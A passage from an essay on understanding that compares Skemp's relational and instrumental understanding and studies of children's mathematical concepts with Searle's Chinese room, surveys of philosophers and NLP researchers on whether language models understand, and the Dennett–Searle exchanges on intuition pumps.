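*Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) gives the usual names for this difference, which Skemp learned from the Norwegian educator Stieg Mellin-Olsen. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had previously called this "rules without reasons" and hadn't counted it as understanding. A pupil who multiplies 47 by 36 correctly but can't say why the second row moves one place to the left has instrumental understanding of long multiplication.

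Skemp points out that such a pupil would be annoyed to hear that he doesn't understand, and would show us a page of right answers. The pupil does understand, in his own sense of the word.

A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field measuring 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The children answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres. The correct answer is about 27,400 square centimetres. The children used the right rule, length times breadth, but didn't know that it works only if both lengths are in the same unit.

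Skemp also tried to help a boy who used the same method as Benny for multiplying decimals. The boy applied it to division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, when the answer is 8. Skemp didn't think the boy was being stupid, because he was extending a method that had always worked. Someone who knew why it worked for multiplication could have seen that division was different.

Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor who has learned only a few fixed routes, such as from his lodgings to the office, will be lost after one wrong turn. Somebody with a mental map can work out a route between any two places and recover from a mistake. Both would look the same to an observer watching them walk to the office. Skemp says it is similarly hard to tell from a pupil's written work how the pupil was thinking, and that talking to the pupil is probably the best way to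 find out.

Instrumental understanding can cover far more than the short list of stored answers that the comparison suggests. The boy's method gives the right product for any two decimals, however long, but he has no way to tell which problems it is for.

Skemp acknowledges that rules are often easier to learn and quicker to use, and that even mathematicians who know the reasons often just apply the rule. Someone who does long multiplication without thinking about place value may still understand it. The test is whether they could explain or adapt the method if they had to.

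### Predicting an answer without working it out

Erlwanger and Skemp describe individual children they noticed because something had gone wrong. Controlled studies can show how common the problem is and whether teaching affects it. In *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) tested fourth- and fifth-graders before and after a short lesson on problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but a child who thinks the equals sign means "write the total here" will put 12. Some children had a lesson on what it means for the two sides to be equal, and others on a correct procedure.

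The lesson on the concept and the lesson on the procedure both improved the children's grasp of the concept. Children who had learned the concept also came up with correct procedures and used them on unfamiliar problems. Those who had learned the procedure used it, but had only limited success applying it to unfamiliar problems. A test with only familiar problems would have missed most of this difference.

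Researchers can also separate the two kinds of knowledge by forbidding calculation. In *Conceptual knowledge of decimal arithmetic*, Lortie-Forgues and Siegler (2017) asked middle-school pupils whether statements such as "0.77 × 0.63 > 0.77" were true. This one is false, because 0.63 of something is less than the whole of it. In two studies, with 55 and 54 pupils, most predicted the wrong direction when multiplying or dividing by decimals below one. Many of them could do the calculations correctly.

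Adults make this mistake too. In *Conceptual Knowledge of Fraction Arithmetic*, Siegler and Lortie-Forgues set a similar task with fractions. Trainee teachers did worse than guessing on multiplication and division by fractions below one, while mathematics and science students at a selective university did well. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the trainee teachers must have had a specific wrong belief, most likely that multiplying always makes a number bigger, as it does with the whole numbers above one that everybody learns first.

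Asking for a rough estimate can reveal the same kind of gap. In 2014, researchers asked 48 American eighth-graders to estimate 12/13 + 7/8, choosing from 1, 2, 19 and 21. Both fractions are close to 1, so the answer is about 2. Only 27 per cent chose it, when guessing would give 25 per cent. In 1978 the figure was 24 per cent. Benny's rule of adding the tops and the bottoms would give 19/21, which is less than 12/13 on its own. A pupil who thought about the size of the fractions would know that this was absurd, even without being able to calculate the right answer.

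These studies don't divide people neatly into those who understand and those who follow rules. Practising a procedure can teach the concept, as the procedure lesson did, and Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, conclude from a review of the evidence that each kind of knowledge supports the other. Researchers also define and test conceptual knowledge in many different ways, and Crooks and Alibali (2014) complain that this makes it hard to find a consistent picture. A shy child might recognise an absurd answer at once but be very bad at explaining why it is absurd, and so seem to understand on one test but not on another.

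### Giving the operator the same tests

Researchers also use altered problems and requests for explanations to test language models, but Searle's operator would pass every such test in Chinese, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The operator could handle an unfamiliar kind of question, explain an earlier answer, and object if a story had somebody eat the same hamburger twice. The real people could do much less. Richards couldn't order a hamburger in French, and Benny went wrong as soon as Erlwanger asked him to add two simple decimals. Their cases show that someone can do well at a limited task without understanding, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that someone could do everything a competent person does and still not understand.

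A lack of understanding may not always show in what people do. We know about Benny because Erlwanger happened to talk to him. A pupil who followed rules blindly but never made a mistake would look like one who understood, so nobody would have had a reason to write about him.

Interviews also work better on people than they would on the room. When Erlwanger asked how 4/11 became 1.5, the boy who explained the answer had worked it out himself, not as part of a larger system. If we question the operator in English, supporters of the systems reply will say that we should have questioned the whole system instead. This difficulty would remain even if the operator memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, because his answers in English and in Chinese would still disagree about whether he understood Chinese.

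## How philosophers, researchers and the public judge the cases

Readers of Searle's story have to decide whether to believe the operator, who says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, or the room's Chinese answers, which suggest that it does. Most philosophers conclude that the room doesn't understand Chinese.

### What philosophers said in 2020

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, one item read simply "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" It was among 60 specialised questions that each went to a random sixth of the participants, although others could volunteer to answer them too. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

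| Philosophers counted | Doesn't understand | Understands |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,030 who gave an answer | 67.1% | 17.8% |
| The same, plus those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough | 60.0% | 16.0% |
| Only those who got the question at random, skips included | 60.1% | 16.2% |
| The random group, corrected for gender and specialism | 59.6% | 14.2% |

The volunteers evidently didn't distort the result, because the random group answered almost identically. Most of the remaining 15 per cent in the first row gave some other answer, such as saying the question was unclear.

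The two thirds shouldn't be read as support for Searle's argument, because someone can give the majority answer and still reject the argument. The Churchlands, for example, think the room doesn't understand Chinese but also think the argument begs the question. The question is also ambiguous between the operator and the whole system, and supporters of the systems reply would want to know which is meant before they answer.

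The majority does not seem to have ruled out minds in machines either. In the same survey, 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27 per cent rejected it. Only 3 per cent thought any AI system of the time was conscious.

### What language researchers said in 2022

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced large language models, were much more evenly divided, though they were answering a different question. The survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified.

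One statement was that at least one generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. The researchers also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and their guesses averaged 49 per cent, so they knew how divided they were. When the statement allowed a model to learn from images or from sensors and actuators as well as text, agreement rose to 67 per cent.

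A third statement was that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. Only 36 per cent agreed, although respondents had predicted that 47 per cent would. At least some researchers must therefore think that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that no text-only test could measure how well it understands.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about the word's meaning. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but no more than 5 per cent called any of them ill-posed. In the United States 61 per cent agreed that a text-only model could understand, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, and 58 per cent of men agreed compared with 37 per cent of women. Researchers in both places read the same papers and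 can test the same models, so evidence about the models is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between them.

The gap also suggests that the famous even split is partly an accident of who responded. People in the United States made up 58 per cent of the respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's main professional association. If they had made up 35 per cent of the respondents, with the same rates of agreement inside and outside the United States, overall agreement would have been about 46 per cent.

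Both surveys predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This matters more for the researchers, who were predicting what models could do. The philosophers were judging an imaginary room whose answers were already perfect, so better models should not change their judgment. If a new survey found philosophers more inclined to say the room understands, the most likely reason would be that they had got used to talking to machines.

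### How the description affects the verdict

Ordinary people readily see minds in things that behave in the right way. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and nearly everyone described the shapes as characters with motives.

Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, argues that philosophers' stories have the reverse effect. Searle explains the room's behaviour by describing an inbox, an outbox, a list of instructions and a man. Adleberg calls this a mechanistic description and thinks it discourages readers from seeing the system as an agent, something with goals of its own. He adopts a psychological theory that people are inclined to think a thing conscious only if they first see it as an agent, and that simple cues prompt them to see it that way, such as eyes, movement and behaviour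 with no obvious physical cause. Searle's room has no eyes and doesn't move, and Searle tells readers the cause of everything it does.

The order in which people learn the facts of a case may also affect how they judge it. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and happens to turn it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and greets his friends, who notice nothing wrong. Adleberg thinks Davidson's readers find it harder than the friends do to believe that the copy has a mind because the readers already know it is a freak arrangement of particles. Block describes functionalists who deliberately take the friends' point of view. They say that if they discovered that their best friend and most valuable colleague was run by a crowd of tiny people inside the head, they would not conclude that the friend had never been intelligent.

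Adleberg concludes that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such systems, because whether someone describes a system mechanistically has no bearing on whether it is conscious. The wording indeed has no bearing, but a mechanistic description can also contain information that does. People rightly stop calling Jones a chess genius when they hear that he is relaying moves between two grandmasters. To show that a verdict is unreliable, one has to keep the facts the same and change only how they are presented.

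The experiments that Adleberg relies on don't directly test whether Searle's wording affects people's judgments about the room. In one of them, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that people were less willing to hold someone responsible for a decision when it was explained in terms of brain chemistry than in terms of thoughts and plans. That supports the general claim, but it concerns responsibility rather than understanding. A direct test would give two groups the same program for answering questions about restaurants. One group would read that the operator compares shapes and makes ticks, and the other that the system keeps track of who ordered what and revises its record as the story goes on. If the second group were much more likely to say that the whole system understood, some of the argument's persuasiveness would come from Searle's choice of words.

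There is some evidence that a single word can have this effect in the debate about "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have no experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether such beings are conceivable. *Zombie Intuitions* uses surveys, an experiment and studies of how people use words to argue that intuitions about this depend partly on framing. It proposes that a word's most familiar sense goes on influencing people after the context has ruled it out. "Room" could easily mislead people in a similar way, since its most familiar sense is a space with walls and a door, which nobody thinks can understand Chinese.

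### Bits of paper and the Library of Congress

Dennett made a similar complaint about Searle in 1982, in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Dennett and Hofstadter had reprinted the article with a reply that misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", and Searle accused them of making the phrase up. Dennett apologised but insisted that the misquotation made no difference. He suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff instead, which sounds much more like a system that might have abilities its parts lack and gives a better idea of how big the program would have to be.

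Searle answered that he had always meant a very large number of bits of paper, so the two of them were describing the same room and differed only in how they led readers to picture it.

Dennett also showed that these judgments can depend on the choice of verb. He had said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that nobody would say that a stomach eats pizza or enjoys it. "Digest" seems to apply to the part, while "enjoy" seems to apply only to the whole person, and Searle's example doesn't show which of them "understand" resembles.

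### A very slow room

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, calls the room an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a particular reaction, and says it also leaves out the importance of speed. Intelligent creatures have to work out what is happening around them in time to act on it. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we could call it "literally a mind" for that reason.

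He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An operator doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of a Chinese speaker's brain activity. In 1987 Dennett thought that electronic computers might never be fast enough to match a brain. Single chips now perform about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, though nobody knows whether Sejnowski's estimate includes everything in the brain that matters.

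Dennett makes a good case that speed matters for coping with the world, but the room only has to answer letters, which don't need quick replies. He also accepts that if everything in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same amount and lose nothing. So his argument doesn't show that a slow room understands less than a fast one, though it does show that readers who think they have pictured the room at work have pictured almost none of it.

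The Churchlands' example of the magnet in a dark room has a similar lesson, since the room stays dark only because the magnet moves too slowly. The example helps Searle's critics by giving us a reason to distrust our verdict on the Chinese room, but it gives us no way to check that verdict. Physicists knew from theory what to look for and had instruments that could detect invisible waves, but there is no comparable instrument for understanding.

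### Shrinking the observer

In Lycan's example, a molecule-sized observer inside a brain finds it absurd that the brain could have experiences, but we know that it does. The same reaction to another system, viewed from among its parts, is therefore poor evidence that the system has no mind.

This counts most heavily against thought experiments that involve crowds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Block imagined the whole population of China standing in for the neurons of a brain. Each citizen has a list of telephone numbers and rings everyone on it whenever their own phone rings. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. It seems incredible that these calls would put China in pain, but a reader who imagines being one of the callers is in the same position as Lycan's observer.

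Block's robot with a single operator avoids the objection, because nobody has to imagine standing in a crowd of tiny parts. Many people still doubt that the robot would have experiences. But as in Searle's story, having only one person in the case is a drawback, because it's natural to look for the robot's mind in the operator's.

Block warns that intuitions of this kind are easy to manipulate, so he asks what prompts a particular intuition. This works well for the table machine, which does very little at any scale, but less well for the Chinese room. People might be responding to the operator's ignorance, the dull paperwork, the slowness or the oddity of a room that understands things, and none of these is much evidence about what the program does.

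### Searle's answer

Searle denies that his argument depends on anyone's sense of what is plausible. He argues that the operator knows that he himself understands no Chinese, just as Searle knows this about himself, and that the rest follows by logic. In his reply to Dennett, he accepts the difference between a system and its parts but says it is irrelevant, because neither has any way to attach meanings to the symbols. He says even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have "syntax but no semantics".

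The first part of this answer is sound. An operator who knows no Chinese has no reason to think otherwise just because the room is bigger, faster or described more kindly. Searle is also right that size alone explains nothing. Dennett's library makes it easier to believe that the system understands, but it doesn't show how the system's symbols get their meaning.

The operator in the Chinese Room can report only on his own understanding. To conclude that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, Searle has to assume either that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning or that no part of a person can understand something the person doesn't. His critics dispute both assumptions.

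Searle relies on implausibility here. In 1980 he wrote that he could hardly imagine anyone accepting the systems reply unless they were "in the grip of an ideology". In the 1982 letter he says that Dennett's view would require a suitably programmed system of beer cans to feel thirsty and to think Proust a better writer than Balzac. He presents this as reducing the view to absurdity, but the implication contains no contradiction. It is absurd only to people who already find it incredible that beer cans could have a mind, and they are imagining a few cans on a string, not the billions such a program would need.

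Dennett finds it equally hard to believe that two systems could control a body in exactly the same way if only one had a mind. Searle replies that this is not mysterious, since a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on quite different principles. The comparison is odd, because both locomotives really do pull the train.
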